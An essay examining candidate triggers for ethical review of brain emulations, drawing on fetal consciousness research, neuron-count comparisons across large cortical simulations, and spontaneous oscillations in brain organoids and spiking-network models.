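*The fetal pain paradox* objects that these chemicals have sedated humans only when injected at high doses, and that fetuses can be roused and respond to stimuli. Premature babies are a further problem for this view, because some now survive birth at 22 or 23 weeks, when many researchers think the cortex is not yet connected. If birth alone started experience, those babies would be conscious months before a fetus of the same age that stayed in the womb. Defenders of the birth view can reply that birth wakes only a brain that is ready, but they must then explain what makes a brain ready.

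The latest dates come from theories that require demanding mental abilities. Derbyshire used to hold such a view, and Birch considers Edmund Rolls's theory the closest current one, which places Rolls in R1. Psyche's *When does the first spark of human consciousness ignite?* describes a biological milestone that might also favour a late date. GABA, a chemical that calms neurons in the mature brain, fully takes on this role only after birth, and without proper inhibition a brain can do little complex computation. *Consciousness in the cradle* (Bayne, Frohlich and colleagues, 2023) reports that some theorists require abilities unlikely to appear before a child's first birthday.

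Bayne and colleagues reject such late dates, concluding that consciousness is probably present in early infancy and may arise before birth. They rely on studies of attention, brain networks whose regions are active together, the combining of information from different senses, and responses to sounds that break a pattern.

Passos-Ferreira and Chalmers (2026), in *A survey of views about infant consciousness*, asked attendees at two 2025 conferences when consciousness first develops. Of the 247 who replied, 44 percent chose the period from about 24 weeks of gestation to birth. Another 13 percent chose an earlier time in the womb, 10 percent chose birth, 13 percent the first six months and 6 percent a later age. The rest were mostly agnostic. Respondents were mostly academics who had chosen to attend conferences on consciousness, and few were clinicians. The survey is still useful to a review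 board because more respondents chose a time before 24 weeks than after six months. The range Bayne and colleagues had described starts at 24 to 26 weeks, so it excludes the earlier group.

### What infants' brains do with a broken pattern

Doctors test awareness in adults partly by asking them to follow commands, which no newborn can do. Researchers therefore look in babies for a brain response that accompanies awareness in adults. One test, which Tristan Bekinschtein and colleagues introduced in 2009, uses sequences of tones with rules at two levels.

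Suppose most sequences consist of three low tones and a high one. The high tone breaks a local rule, because it differs from the tones just before it, but it fits the global rule that sequences end high. A sequence of four low tones breaks the global rule, although nothing changes within the sequence. Adults in a coma or asleep can still detect local changes, but they do not show the response to a broken global rule, which requires the brain to hold whole sequences in memory for several seconds. Researchers therefore treat the global response as a sign of conscious processing.

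Moser and colleagues played such sequences to 56 fetuses between 25 and 40 weeks. The mother lay against an array of 156 magnetic sensors shaped to fit her abdomen, and a sound balloon between her and the sensors delivered the tones. In each block the fetus heard the usual sequence 30 times, then 180 more sequences, a quarter of which broke the global rule. Fetal brain activity is difficult to detect this way, and 81 of the 105 recordings, from 43 fetuses, contained usable brain activity.

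In fetuses of 35 weeks or more, responses differed between sequences that broke the global rule and those that followed it (*p* = 0.011). The team found no difference in the younger group (*p* = 0.56), but the effect did not differ significantly between the two groups (*p* = 0.14). The team chose the 35-week cut-off to make the groups similar in size, ran many tests without correcting for the number, and described the work as exploratory. The study gives some reason to think that older fetuses learn the global rule, but very little reason to think the ability appears at 35 weeks.

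Among the older fetuses, the effect appeared only in those with highly variable heart rates, a sign of an active state. This difference would be hard to explain if sedation in the womb kept all fetuses equally unconscious.

The same laboratory had earlier tested 20 newborns aged 13 to 59 days. They responded clearly to local changes between 200 and 400 milliseconds after the odd tone. The planned test for the global rule, between 800 and 1,000 milliseconds, found no effect. Moser and colleagues then searched the recordings and found a difference between 720 and 745 milliseconds, which was strong in the five infants with the most variable heart rates and absent in the five with the least. All the infants had heard the tones at least once before birth, in the fetal study. By three months, according to *The origins of time*, infants process local and global violations through partly separate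 brain systems.

Three-quarters of the specialists in the 2026 survey think newborns are conscious, yet the response measured by the global test is barely detectable in newborns. A fetus that fails the test could be unconscious, asleep, or too far from the sensors. Using the response as a landmark would miss many cases that should trigger a review.

For vision, Kouider and colleagues (2013), in *A neural marker of perceptual consciousness in infants*, flashed faces to babies between 5 and 15 months old. The shortest flashes were too fast for even an adult to notice, and the researchers gradually lengthened them. In adults, one late brain response jumps, rather than growing steadily, when the flashes become about long enough for people to report seeing the image. The babies showed a similar jump, but in the five-month-olds the response was weak and began about 900 milliseconds after the image,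 compared with about 750 in older infants.

The researchers had not expected to find this possible sign of consciousness in five-month-old babies. Science News reported the finding under the headline *Disputed signs of consciousness seen in babies' brains*. A baby cannot confirm having seen anything, so the interpretation assumes that the brain pattern means the same thing in infants as in adults. Even if it does, the result is compatible with almost any date for the start of experience, because a brain might be conscious long before it produces this response.

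### Newborn pain

Surgeons had to decide how to treat babies while theorists argued. In 1985 Jill Lawson's premature son Jeffrey underwent hours of heart surgery and died five weeks later. Lawson then learned that he had been given a paralysing drug but nothing for pain. The anaesthetist told her that Jeffrey had been too sick for powerful anaesthetics, and that she had never seen proof that premature babies feel pain. Lawson found that the practice was widespread and began campaigning against it.

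At about the same time, K. J. S. Anand, then at Oxford, led a randomised trial comparing light and deep anaesthesia in newborns having surgery. Under light anaesthesia, the newborns' stress responses were three to five times as large as those of adults, large enough to endanger the babies. In 1987 the American Academy of Pediatrics and the American Society of Anesthesiology jointly recommended anaesthesia and pain relief for newborns.

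Anand and his colleague Hickey wrote that the data could not show whether newborns experienced their reactions to injury subjectively. Birch credits the professional bodies for not demanding more proof. Patrick McGrath, an expert on pain in children, thinks the public outcry was probably essential as well. Later research linked pain and stress in newborns to lasting developmental problems, so even a doctor who doubts that newborns feel pain now has a medical reason to treat them as if they do.

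From about 18 weeks, surgery can provoke a stress response in the fetus, which may bring on early labour, and sudden fetal movement can spoil the operation. These risks justify anaesthetising the fetus directly, whether or not it feels pain. Yet in 2013 a team led by Carlo Bellieni reviewed published fetal operations and found that surgeons had attempted direct pain relief in fewer than half.

Brain emulation lacks this common ground. A burst of simulated stress hormone will not start labour or stunt a child's growth. At worst it spoils a run that the team can restart from a saved copy. A sceptic therefore has no medical reason to accept precautions for an emulation, and anyone proposing them can argue only from the possibility of suffering.

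### The limits of the comparison

A fetus, like an embryo, develops in a fixed order. A doctor who sees distinct sleep states in a baby born at 32 weeks can therefore assume that the baby also has billions of neurons, connections from thalamus to cortex and a working brainstem, all of which are harder to measure.

A modeller can break every one of these links. A single equation could drive a sleep rhythm in a network of a thousand neurons. A complete connectome could run without sensory input. A short program could pass the Moser test without modelling a brain, by counting tone sequences and producing a larger signal whenever the global rule was broken. The test has some credibility in people because researchers compared waking adults with sleepers and coma patients. No equivalent comparison exists for software, because it would require emulations already known to be conscious or unconscious.

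The fixed order also limits what researchers can learn from fetuses about the causes of experience. Connections from the thalamus, responses to sound, sleep states and the first continuous EEG all appear within a few weeks of one another. If experience starts during those weeks, studies of normal fetuses cannot show which landmark matters. Premature birth changes the brain's age at birth, but the other landmarks still appear together. A board that chose one row of the timetable as the trigger for reviewing emulations would be guessing which landmark matters.

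If software can be sentient, the timetable might apply almost unchanged to a faithful emulation of a fetal brain scanned at a known age. For other projects, the theories behind the rival dates are more useful than the dates, because they involve specific parts of the brain. Before running a model, a team can check whether it includes a superior colliculus, or a thalamus connected to a cortex. Some models will combine features in ways that do not occur in a fetus. A slab of emulated adult cortex, for example, would have mature neurons and dense synapses but no midbrain, whereas a fetus has a working midbrain long before its cortex matures.

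## Neuron and synapse count: the mouse cortex on a supercomputer

In November 2025 researchers presented something close to such a slab of cortex, a simulation of an entire mouse cortex, although it copied no particular brain. Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute in Seattle and Tadashi Yamazaki of the University of Electro-Communications in Tokyo led the work, which ran on Fugaku, Japan's flagship supercomputer. The model had nearly ten million neurons, 26 billion synapses and 86 connected regions, according to the University of Electro-Communications' *One of World's Most Detailed Virtual Brain Simulations is Changing How We Study the Brain* (2025). The simplest landmark would be a set number of neurons or synapses above which a project needs ethical review.

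### What ran on Fugaku

Unlike a point neuron, which has a single voltage, each neuron in the Fugaku model was a tree of hundreds of compartments, short stretches of the cell with their own voltages, so a signal could fade as it travelled along a branch. According to the Allen Institute's release of the same title, the simulation also tracked the flow of ions. The website of Neulite, the program that ran the model, describes the neurons as perisomatic. In such models, the ion channels that generate spikes are on the cell body, and the branches only conduct signals passively.

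That simplification could matter for sentience. Some theorists in Birch's R2 group stress the large pyramidal neurons of the cortex, whose branches can generate electrical events in a living brain. Those events may be what makes the cells special, and the model left them out despite its hundreds of compartments.

The researchers took neuron properties from the Allen Cell Types Database and wiring from the Allen Connectivity Atlas. The atlas shows how strongly each region of the mouse brain projects to the others, but not which neurons connect to each other, so the team filled in individual connections statistically. The result is a simulation rather than an emulation because it does not reproduce any individual mouse's connectome.

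Fugaku took at most 32 seconds to compute one second of activity. Arkhipov told GeekWire that models this detailed often run thousands of times slower than real time, even when they are much smaller. The simulated cortex was in a resting state, with no plasticity, no chemical signals such as dopamine, no detailed sensory input, and no thalamus, brainstem or body. A mouse has about 70 million neurons, so roughly 60 million were missing. Arkhipov cautioned that being able to run the model does not make it a full or faithful copy of the cortex, but he thinks Fugaku could hold an equally detailed model of a whole macaque brain, with 6 billion neurons.

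### Larger runs with simpler neurons

Other teams had passed ten million neurons years earlier with point neurons. *Digital Twin Brain* (2023) and *CORTEX* (2024) list many of the earlier runs, and *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes the most recent. In the table below, only the Fugaku model had neurons with branches.

| Year | Simulation | Neurons | Synapses |
|---|---|---|---|
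| 2007 | IBM, mouse-scale cortex | 8 million | 50 billion |
| 2009 | IBM, cat-scale cortex | 1.6 billion | 8.9 trillion |
| 2014 | K computer, cortical network | 1.86 billion | 11.1 trillion |
| 2019 | K computer, layered sheet of cortex | 6.04 billion | 24.5 trillion |
| by 2021 | K computer, human-scale cerebellum | 68 billion | not listed |
| 2024 | Digital Brain, human scale | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion |
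| 2025 | Fugaku, mouse cortex | 9 million | 26 billion |
| 2026 | CerebroSim, human scale | 86 billion | 100 trillion |

*Digital Twin Brain* gives a synapse count for the cat-scale run that is a tenth of the figure here, apparently because of a misplaced decimal point. IBM's mouse-scale model had about twice as many synapses as the Fugaku model, eighteen years earlier.

CerebroSim is the largest run in the table. Feng and colleagues divided the brain into about 20,000 small blocks and gave each block neurons in proportion to the grey matter that MRI showed there. Each cortical block holds about 870,000 neurons. They used a second type of scan, which follows nerve fibres, to set how likely neurons in one block were to connect with neurons in another. The scans cannot show individual cells, so the program draws the connections at random according to these probabilities.

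It does not need to store them either, because the program can regenerate a neuron's synapses from the same random seed each time the neuron fires, then discard them. This saves a lot of memory, but it works only because the synapses never change. Feng and colleagues left plasticity out because they thought biologists knew too little to set its parameters across a whole brain. A model whose synapses changed with experience would have to store the changes, which makes a very high synapse count harder to reach.

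Reported neuron counts need checking. Tangermann, in *Scientists Preparing to Simulate Human Brain on Supercomputer*, wrote that a team had demonstrated a network of 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections that could run on JUPITER, a European supercomputer in Germany. The technical paper, *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues, 2025), reports runs on at most 1,024 graphics processors. With the number of neurons the team placed on each processor, that comes to about 230 million neurons. The 20 billion figure is the team's estimate of what JUPITER could hold.

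Markus Diesmann, who leads the JUPITER work, argues that large networks can do things that small ones cannot, which is a reason to pay some attention to size. Thomas Nowotny of the University of Sussex replies that modellers can make "simulations of the size of a brain" but not simulations of the brain.

### A gate at one million neurons

The animals that modellers want to copy differ enormously in size.

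| Animal | Neurons in the nervous system or brain | Synapses |
|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | about 5,000 |
| Fruit fly | about 140,000 | 54.5 million |
| Honeybee | just under 1 million | not yet counted |
| Mouse | about 70 million, of which 10 million in the cortex | not yet counted |
| Human | about 86 billion | about 100 trillion, by estimate |

The worm's synapse figure covers only chemical synapses between neurons. The worm also has about 600 gap junctions and 2,000 connections to muscle, so the total depends on which connections a reviewer counts. Neuron counts for the human cortex also vary. Arkhipov gives 21 billion, while Birch uses 16 billion.

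If a review board set its gate at one million neurons, the Fugaku team, whose model has nine million, would have to stop and apply for permission. Theorists who hold R4 or R5 would find no midbrain in the model. Those who hold R2 or R3 would find a cortex, but most of them would not expect a cortex to be conscious without input from a thalamus or arousal by a brainstem. The board would probably conclude that the gate had produced a false trigger.

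A team could run a complete emulation of a fly brain without review, even if it connected the emulation to a virtual body, as Eon Systems claims to have done. A bee emulation would fall just under the limit, although Birch counts bees as sentience candidates. An emulated zebrafish larva would also fall under it, although the larva is a vertebrate with a midbrain and so falls within R4 as well as R5. If software can be sentient, each of these emulations might need a review that the limit would not trigger.

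The board could lower the gate to 100,000 neurons, which would include the fly. But Golosio and colleagues tested their software on a random network with 225,000 neurons on each graphics processor. The network had one excitatory and one inhibitory population, and any neuron could connect to any other. With the lower gate, anyone who ran that benchmark on a single processor would need ethical approval, as would anyone who modelled a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, which holds about 120,000 neurons.

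No neuron or synapse count separates these cases correctly, because the fly brain is the most worrying of the three but smaller than both the benchmark and the mouse cortex.

### The cerebellum

The human brain provides the clearest evidence against using neuron counts to locate consciousness. The cerebellum has about 69 billion neurons, roughly four-fifths of the brain's total, and helps to control movement and predict the sensations that movement will produce. Birch points out that anyone who looked for the seat of consciousness by counting neurons would choose the cerebellum and be wrong. People born without a cerebellum have trouble controlling movement, but their cognition can otherwise develop normally. Birch finds no evidence that the cerebellum generates conscious experience, and strong evidence that it does not.

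Birch uses this case against any theory that ties sentience to the region with the most neurons and ignores what the neurons do. The same objection applies to a review gate based on neuron count. The human-scale cerebellum simulated on the K computer had 68 billion neurons, more than seven thousand times as many as the Fugaku mouse cortex, so under such a gate it would have been one of the most serious cases in the field's history.

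The argument shows that a huge number of neurons is not enough for experience, but not that numbers are irrelevant in the regions that do matter. A cortex or midbrain might need some minimum number of neurons to support experience. A board could try to allow for this by leaving the cerebellum out of its count. But to decide which other regions to leave out, it would need a theory of sentience, which a simple count was supposed to make unnecessary.

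The cerebellum also complicates the definition of a "whole brain" model. Zanichelli and colleagues require such a model to have 90 percent of the brain's neurons. A faithful emulation of a human brain without its cerebellum would have only about 20 percent, although a person born without a cerebellum is plainly conscious.

### Synapses, seconds and computing power

A neuron count leaves out fidelity, wiring, plasticity and the length of the run. Each of the obvious alternatives recovers some of this information.

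Counting synapses distinguishes a connected network from a collection of isolated cells, but it doesn't show whether the connections copy an animal's or how detailed the neurons are. Golosio and colleagues also ran an established model of 32 vision-related areas of the macaque cortex. It has 24.2 billion synapses, nearly the same number as the Fugaku model, but fewer than half as many neurons, all of them point neurons. A gate based on synapse count would treat the two models as almost identical. The largest random network that the team ran had about 2.6 trillion synapses, a hundred times as many as the mouse cortex.

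A neuron count is also the same for a model that runs for a tenth of a second and one that runs for a year, although the longer run could contain far more suffering if the model can suffer at all. A board could multiply neurons by simulated seconds. Ten seconds of the Fugaku cortex would come to 90 million neuron-seconds and an hour of a fly brain to about 500 million, so the fly would rank higher. Simulated time is the right measure here because the model goes through the same sequence of states however slowly the computer runs it.

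This measure would usefully make a team justify long runs and large numbers of copies, but it cannot show whether a model has any experiences to add up. A long enough run of the random benchmark would exceed any limit, while a brief run of a faithful mouse emulation might stay below one.

Computing power comes closest to capturing fidelity, because more detailed neurons take more computation to simulate. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a mouse neuron with one to five compartments needs between 0.3 and 4 million calculations per simulated second. Feng and colleagues report an estimated 7.31 quadrillion calculations per second for the Fugaku run. Each simulated second took 32 seconds to run, which works out at about 26 billion calculations per neuron, thousands of times more than the one-to-five-compartment models need.

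But the computing power a model needs also depends on how efficiently its program is written. When CerebroSim regenerates synapses instead of storing them, it does extra calculations to save memory, and the model behaves the same way. A gate on computing power would treat the two versions differently. A team could also get under the limit by finding a more efficient method, without changing anything that might matter to the model's welfare.

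None of these measures reflects wiring, which distinguishes a copy of a brain from a random network of the same size. A board also cannot combine them into one score without deciding how to weigh fidelity against neuron count.

### An early filter

The best argument for a neuron count is that it takes almost no effort to use. A modeller has to choose the number of neurons before running anything, and an inspector can read it in the code. Of the four tests drawn from the primitive streak, a count does well on observability, and a low enough threshold would do well on earliness. It does badly on specificity, but false triggers are tolerable if they only require the modeller to fill in a short form. The modeller could state on the form whether the wiring comes from an animal's connectome, which regions the model includes and whether it has a body. The random benchmark would then need no further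 review, while a fly emulation would go to a full review.

A threshold of this kind still needs a justification. One above 300 neurons would exempt the worm, which learns to associate smells with food or harm and has states that resemble sleep. Few of the theories in Birch's range give much reason to think worms are sentient, but a board that exempted them on those grounds would be judging sentience as well as counting neurons. A neuron count can also miss some simulations entirely. Some modellers describe the average activity of thousands of neurons with a single equation, and a whole human brain modelled this way contains no individual neurons. Such a model would not meet the minimum standard for an emulation, so a rule confined to emulations would not cover it. A rule meant to cover any simulation that might be sentient would need some other way to identify it.

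### Counts and moral weight

A filter only has to pick out the projects that deserve a closer look. Some writers on animal welfare have used neuron counts more ambitiously, as a rough measure of moral weight, which is how much one animal's pleasure or pain should count compared with another's. Adam Shriver examined this use for Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that compares ways of doing good, in *Why Neuron Counts Shouldn't Be Used as Proxies for Moral Weight* (2022).

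Shriver considers several arguments for using neuron counts as a measure of moral weight. One is that animals with more neurons may be more intelligent, and intelligence may go with moral weight. He doubts both steps, since neuron number is an imperfect guide to intelligence and a more intelligent animal does not obviously suffer more. Another is that extra neurons may produce more consciousness, or more intense pleasure and pain, but he finds that many versions of this argument fit poorly with what is known about how brains work. A third is that a brain may need a minimum number of neurons for the mental abilities that matter morally. Here he finds no straightforward evidence that differences in neuron number reliably predict the capacities that matter for welfare. He concludes that neuron counts should not be the sole measure, but that they can contribute to a score that also includes evidence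 about those capacities.

Making moral weight strictly proportional to neuron count has implications that are hard to accept, even for animals. An elephant has an estimated 257 billion neurons, nearly all of them in the cerebellum. That is three times as many as a person has, so one elephant would count for three people.

A neuron is roughly the same kind of thing across animal species, but a simulated neuron can be anything from a single voltage with a threshold to a tree of several hundred compartments. Applying the same strict neuron count to models would give CerebroSim, whose synapses are random, the weight of a human being, and the far more detailed mouse cortex model about one ten-thousandth of that.

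## Spontaneous oscillations: organoids that resemble preterm EEG

Reviewers might prefer a landmark based on neural activity to a neuron count, which is the same whether the neurons are silent or firing. Oscillations are rhythmic rises and falls in the combined activity of many neurons, and they are spontaneous when the network generates them without a rhythmic stimulus. They drew wide ethical attention in 2019, when a laboratory at the University of California, San Diego, reported that organoids, small balls of human brain tissue, produced bursts of activity like those in the EEG of premature babies.

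### Ten months in a dish

In *Complex oscillatory waves emerging from cortical organoids model early human brain network development*, Trujillo, Gao and colleagues (2019) used human stem cells to grow cortical organoids, which contain cell types of the cortex and little else. They put about four million cells in each well of a rotating plate, and the motion kept the cells afloat, so they clumped into spheres. Chemicals in the medium directed them to become cortical tissue, and growth factors made them multiply and then mature. After about a month the organoids needed only fresh medium every three or four days.

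To track how the mix of cells changed, the team measured gene activity in nearly 16,000 individual cells from organoids of different ages. At one month, more than 70 percent were progenitors, which had not yet become neurons. At three and six months, excitatory neurons and supporting glial cells were the most common. Neurons that release GABA, which reduces activity in the mature brain, appeared mostly after six months and made up about 15 percent of all neurons by ten months.

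At six weeks, the researchers placed two or three organoids in each well of a plate. The floor of each well had 64 electrodes, 0.2 mm apart. From the eighth week to the fortieth, they recorded eight wells for four minutes once a week. The electrodes picked up spikes from groups of neurons and the local field potential, a slower signal from the summed currents of many cells.

At two months the organoids were silent most of the time, but about every 20 seconds most of the neurons fired together in a burst with a single peak. From four months, a second peak followed the first after 300 to 500 milliseconds, and by six months a burst typically had several peaks, at two or three per second. Neurospheres, which are simpler balls of neurons, never developed this rhythm, so a spherical clump of cells is not enough to produce it.

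After six months the bursts became more frequent and less alike. The team tracked this with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the intervals between bursts divided by the mean interval. It is 0 if bursts are evenly spaced and about 1 if they occur at random. In the organoids it rose from about 0 at two months to about 1 at ten months.

The synchronised bursts stopped when the team blocked the receptors for glutamate, the main excitatory transmitter. Bicuculline, which blocks one type of GABA receptor, made the bursts more frequent but removed every peak after the first. So in six-month organoids, excitation starts the bursts, and their rhythm depends on GABA signalling.

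### An age estimate from babies' EEG

The organoids' bursts and silences resemble the intermittent EEG of very premature babies. Richard Gao, who analysed the organoid recordings, writes in *oscillating organoids* (2019) that early drafts of the paper only showed one baby's trace beside an organoid's, and that reviewers objected. The team then found a public dataset with 567 sets of EEG measurements from 39 preterm infants at 24 to 38 weeks of gestation.

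Each set contained 23 measurements. The team kept the 12 that it could sensibly compare with an organoid, which has no skull to blur the signal and no second hemisphere. Nine described the timing of bursts, such as the number per hour, and three described the strength of different frequencies. The team then fitted a regression, a formula that multiplies each measurement by a weight and adds up the results, to estimate the babies' ages. The fitting method penalised large weights, which makes a formula less likely to fit the quirks of a small sample. The researchers tested the formula on babies left out of the fitting, then applied it to the organoids with the weights fixed.

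The formula estimated the organoids' age poorly before about 25 weeks in culture, but after that its average estimate stayed close to their actual time in culture. The researchers also tried the formula on mouse neurons, on flat layers of neurons from human stem cells and on cultured cells from human fetal brains. Estimated age rose significantly with true age only for the organoids and the held-out babies. The fetal cells came from real developing brains, so the formula's failure on them shows that it detects more than the presence of immature human brain cells.

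Individual estimates vary widely around the averages. Gao calls the variance "horrendously large" and says the formula was still giving negative ages at 40 weeks. For this reason, the team reported a correlation instead of the average error. A correlation shows only that the estimates rise with time. If the formula gave 10, 14 and 18 weeks for organoids aged 30, 34 and 38 weeks, the correlation would be perfect even though every estimate was 20 weeks too low.

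Gao defends the choice because nobody knows how many weeks of growth in a dish correspond to a week in the womb, and he was surprised that the two seemed to match at all. Comparisons of gene activity give a younger age for six-month organoids, roughly 16 to 21 weeks after conception (18 to 23 weeks of gestation), according to the review *Regional specification and complementation with non-neuroectodermal cells in human brain organoids*.

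The algorithm converts 12 numbers into an age, whatever their source. It was not used to distinguish organoids from preterm babies, despite the title of the university's announcement, Buschman's *Machine Learning Algorithm Can't Distinguish These Lab Mini-Brains from Preemie Babies*. Gao compares the analysis to foggy glasses that make a car look like a small elephant. The electrodes record only part of the organoid's activity, the burst timings capture only part of the recording, and the formula reduces those timings to one number.

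Trujillo and colleagues list several caveats. Illness, medication and differences in equipment may have affected the babies' EEGs. The formula cannot be applied to healthy adults, whose EEG has no such bursts. They do not claim that an organoid is functionally equivalent to a cortex of any age, and they note that the organoids are about a million times smaller than a human brain.

Other scientists were impressed but cautious. Giorgia Quadrato, who also grows brain organoids, told The New York Times (2019) that people would say the organoids were like the brains of preterm infants, and added, "No, they are not." In Scientific American's *Lab-Grown "Mini Brains" Can Now Mimic the Neural Activity*, the organoid researcher Jürgen Knoblich objected that the electrodes gave only a two-dimensional reading. Christof Koch said in the same article that the organoids almost certainly feel nothing, because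 they lack neurons for sensing pain and circuits for processing it. Alysson Muotri, who runs the San Diego laboratory, told The New York Times that some colleagues think organoids will never be conscious, but that he was "not so sure".

### Organoid recordings since 2019

Later studies support the claim that organoids oscillate, but not the claim that this makes them like babies. In *Temporal Evolution of Neural Activity in Human Brain Organoids*, Mensah-Brown, Lim and colleagues (2021) used thin linear probes to record individual cells in forebrain organoids at 77, 100 and 130 days, which addresses part of Knoblich's objection. In *Functional neuronal circuitry and oscillatory dynamics in human brain organoids*, Sharf, van der Molen and colleagues (2022) also reported oscillations. The review *GABAergic interneuron diversity and organization* describes an experiment in which cortical organoids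 fused with tissue rich in inhibitory neurons produced complex oscillations that purely cortical organoids did not, which agrees with the bicuculline result.

Researchers cannot record from inside an intact human embryonic brain, so they cannot directly check whether an organoid's activity develops as a fetus's does. Mice allow closer comparison, and Hernandez, Schweiger and colleagues (2026) have begun to use organoids made from mouse cells in *Establishing mouse forebrain organoids as models of intrinsic cortical network assembly*.

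Some reviews of the field claim more than the recordings justify. *Real-time sensing-integrated organoid-on-a-chip platforms* presents synchrony, oscillations and entropy as quantifiable measures of "proto-conscious states". These measures are hard to validate because no organoid is already known to be conscious, and tests for consciousness in software face the same obstacle.

### How excitation, inhibition and delay make a rhythm

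A network can oscillate with very little biological detail. Brunel (2000), in *Dynamics of Sparsely Connected Networks of Excitatory and Inhibitory Spiking Neurons*, simulated 10,000 excitatory and 2,500 inhibitory point neurons. Each received input from 1,000 excitatory and 250 inhibitory neurons chosen at random, and from 1,000 excitatory neurons outside the network that fired at random times. An excitatory spike raised the receiving neuron's voltage by 0.1 millivolts after a 1.5-millisecond delay, and a neuron fired when its voltage reached 20 millivolts above rest.

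Two quantities largely decide what this network does. One is *g*, the strength of an inhibitory synapse relative to an excitatory one. Excitatory synapses are four times as numerous, so the two kinds cancel out when *g* is 4, and inhibition dominates above that. The other is the firing rate of the outside cells, ν<sub>ext</sub>. Brunel compares it with ν<sub>thr</sub>, the rate that would just bring a neuron to its threshold if the rest of the network were silent. A neuron's voltage leaks away with a time constant of 20 milliseconds, so

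ν<sub>thr</sub> = 20 mV / (1,000 synapses × 0.1 mV × 0.02 s) = 10 spikes per second.

When inhibition dominates and the outside drive exceeds this threshold, the network can settle at a firing rate where inhibition cancels the excess drive. This rate is about (ν<sub>ext</sub> − ν<sub>thr</sub>) / (*g*/4 − 1). With *g* at 5 and the outside cells firing 20 times a second, the formula gives 10 / 0.25, or 40 spikes per second. Brunel's simulated neurons averaged 37.7 spikes per second.

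This balance can fail because inhibition arrives late. A simplified cycle runs as follows:

1. By chance, activity rises slightly above the steady rate. The inhibition reaching the neurons still reflects the lower activity of 1.5 milliseconds earlier, so activity keeps rising.
2. The extra spikes now produce extra inhibition, and activity peaks and falls.
3. When activity is back at the steady rate, the neurons are still receiving the strong inhibition from the peak, so activity falls too far.
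4. The weak inhibition from this trough arrives, activity recovers, and it overshoots again.

Each stage lasts roughly one delay, so a full cycle takes about four. With a delay of 1.5 milliseconds, a cycle takes about 6 milliseconds, which gives a frequency of about 167 cycles per second. Doubling the delay to 3 milliseconds halves the frequency to about 83. The rhythm sustains itself if inhibition is strong enough; otherwise each swing is smaller than the last and the rhythm dies out.

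A slower rhythm appears when the outside drive is close to the threshold. A small dip in activity then silences almost the whole network, and the voltages need tens of milliseconds to build up again. Brunel ran the same 12,500 neurons at four settings:

| Inhibition (*g*) | Outside drive (multiple of ν<sub>thr</sub>) | The network as a whole | Individual neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | almost fully synchronised | fire regularly at high rates |
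| 6 | 4 | fast rhythm, 180 cycles per second | fire irregularly, about 61 times per second |
| 5 | 2 | nearly steady, with ripples that soon fade | fire irregularly, about 38 times per second |
| 4.5 | 0.9 | slow rhythm, 22 cycles per second | fire irregularly, about 5 or 6 times per second |

In the two middle rows, a moderate change in both settings turns a steady network into an oscillating one. When Brunel spread the delays evenly between 0 and 3 milliseconds, the network stayed steady over a much wider range of settings.

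The peaks of the rhythm in the San Diego organoids were hundreds of milliseconds apart, so a slower process must cause it. Gao writes that the team was not sure what produced the rhythm, or whether GABA was already inhibitory at that stage.

### The Blue Brain microcircuit

Detailed models can also switch between synchronous and asynchronous activity. In 2015 the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss programme led by Henry Markram, published a simulation of a small block of young rat cortex with about 31,000 branching neurons. The researchers varied the calcium around the simulated cells. In living tissue, a spike arriving at the end of a nerve fibre lets in calcium, which triggers the release of transmitter, so more calcium makes a synapse more likely to respond to each spike. The simulated neurons fired together in bursts at the higher calcium concentrations common in brain-slice experiments, and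 more independently at lower concentrations, closer to those in a living animal.

*Quantitative anatomy and biophysical modeling of ascending neuromodulatory systems* explains the method in a later version of the model. A function converts the calcium concentration into each synapse's probability of releasing transmitter. A constant current into each cell body represents the effect of potassium, which makes neurons easier to fire. These two controls work roughly like Brunel's, since one changes the effect of the synapses and the other changes the drive to the neurons.

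Modellers choose the state of activity they want a simulated network to produce. For *Cortical cell assemblies and their underlying connectivity*, researchers simulated 211,712 neurons at a calcium concentration of 1.05 millimoles per litre. Most of the synapses a real neuron receives come from regions outside the model, so the team injected random input into every cell body to replace the missing input. They set its mean and variance so that the network would fire asynchronously at low rates and respond realistically to whisker touch. The procedure came from *Modeling and simulation of neocortical micro- and mesocircuitry* (Isbister, Ecker and colleagues, 2026).

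### Oscillations as a trigger for review

In an emulation, a program can add up the spikes in each millisecond and look for a rhythm in the total, and an inspector can repeat the calculation from the saved file. The board would still have to define an oscillation. Trujillo and colleagues counted one where a frequency stood out above the smooth background that all neural recordings show, but a project could dispute how far it must stand out. Point neurons, which have no branches, also generate no realistic local field potential, so a board would need a substitute such as the spike total.

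The main weakness of oscillations as a trigger for review is false triggers, because simple simulated networks also oscillate. Brunel's network does so with fewer than a tenth of a fly's neurons and without copying any animal's wiring. Shrinking it to 2,500 neurons makes its oscillations more prominent, according to *Topological exploration of artificial neuronal network dynamics* (2018). In *Phase Diagram of Spiking Neural Networks*, Seyed-allaei (2013) simulated many random networks and found that some with the usual proportions of cells and connections oscillated at frequencies typical of human EEG, even without outside stimuli. Anyone can simulate Brunel's network with Schmitt's *Example: Brunel_2000* (2022), a short script in the manual of the free simulator Brian, so a rule requiring review of every oscillating network would also cover student exercises.

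Slow synchronous waves are also a poor sign of experience in animals that clearly can have it. *Scaling of a Large-Scale Simulation of Synchronous Slow-Wave and Asynchronous Awake-Like Activity* (Pastorelli, Capone and colleagues, 2019) describes these waves as characteristic of deep sleep and anaesthesia, whereas the waking cortex shows fluctuating, asynchronous activity. Discover's *Brainwaves in Organoids?* notes that the San Diego organoids' rhythm of two to three cycles per second matches the delta waves of deep sleep. It adds that the organoids lack the pathways that wake a cortex, so one that matured further might be "forever asleep". A rule based on slow waves would require review for an emulation of an anaesthetised mouse, but might not for an emulation of the same mouse awake.

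Faster rhythms do accompany waking behaviour. Brunel mentions oscillations at about 40 cycles per second in the hippocampus of exploring rats. But he notes that recordings from living cortex and hippocampus often show no prominent oscillation. A modeller who wanted to avoid review could vary the delays or weaken the inhibition until the rhythm disappeared, and the resulting model might be closer to a waking brain.

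The timing is also a problem for anyone who takes the midbrain theories seriously, because the oscillations start too late. *Development and function of human cerebral cortex neural networks* dates the first oscillations in the human cortex to about halfway through gestation, roughly two months after Birch would start treating a fetus as a sentience candidate. Spontaneous waves may have a different function at that age. Gao points out that the developing brain seems to need them to wire itself correctly, but an emulation built from an adult connectome is already wired.

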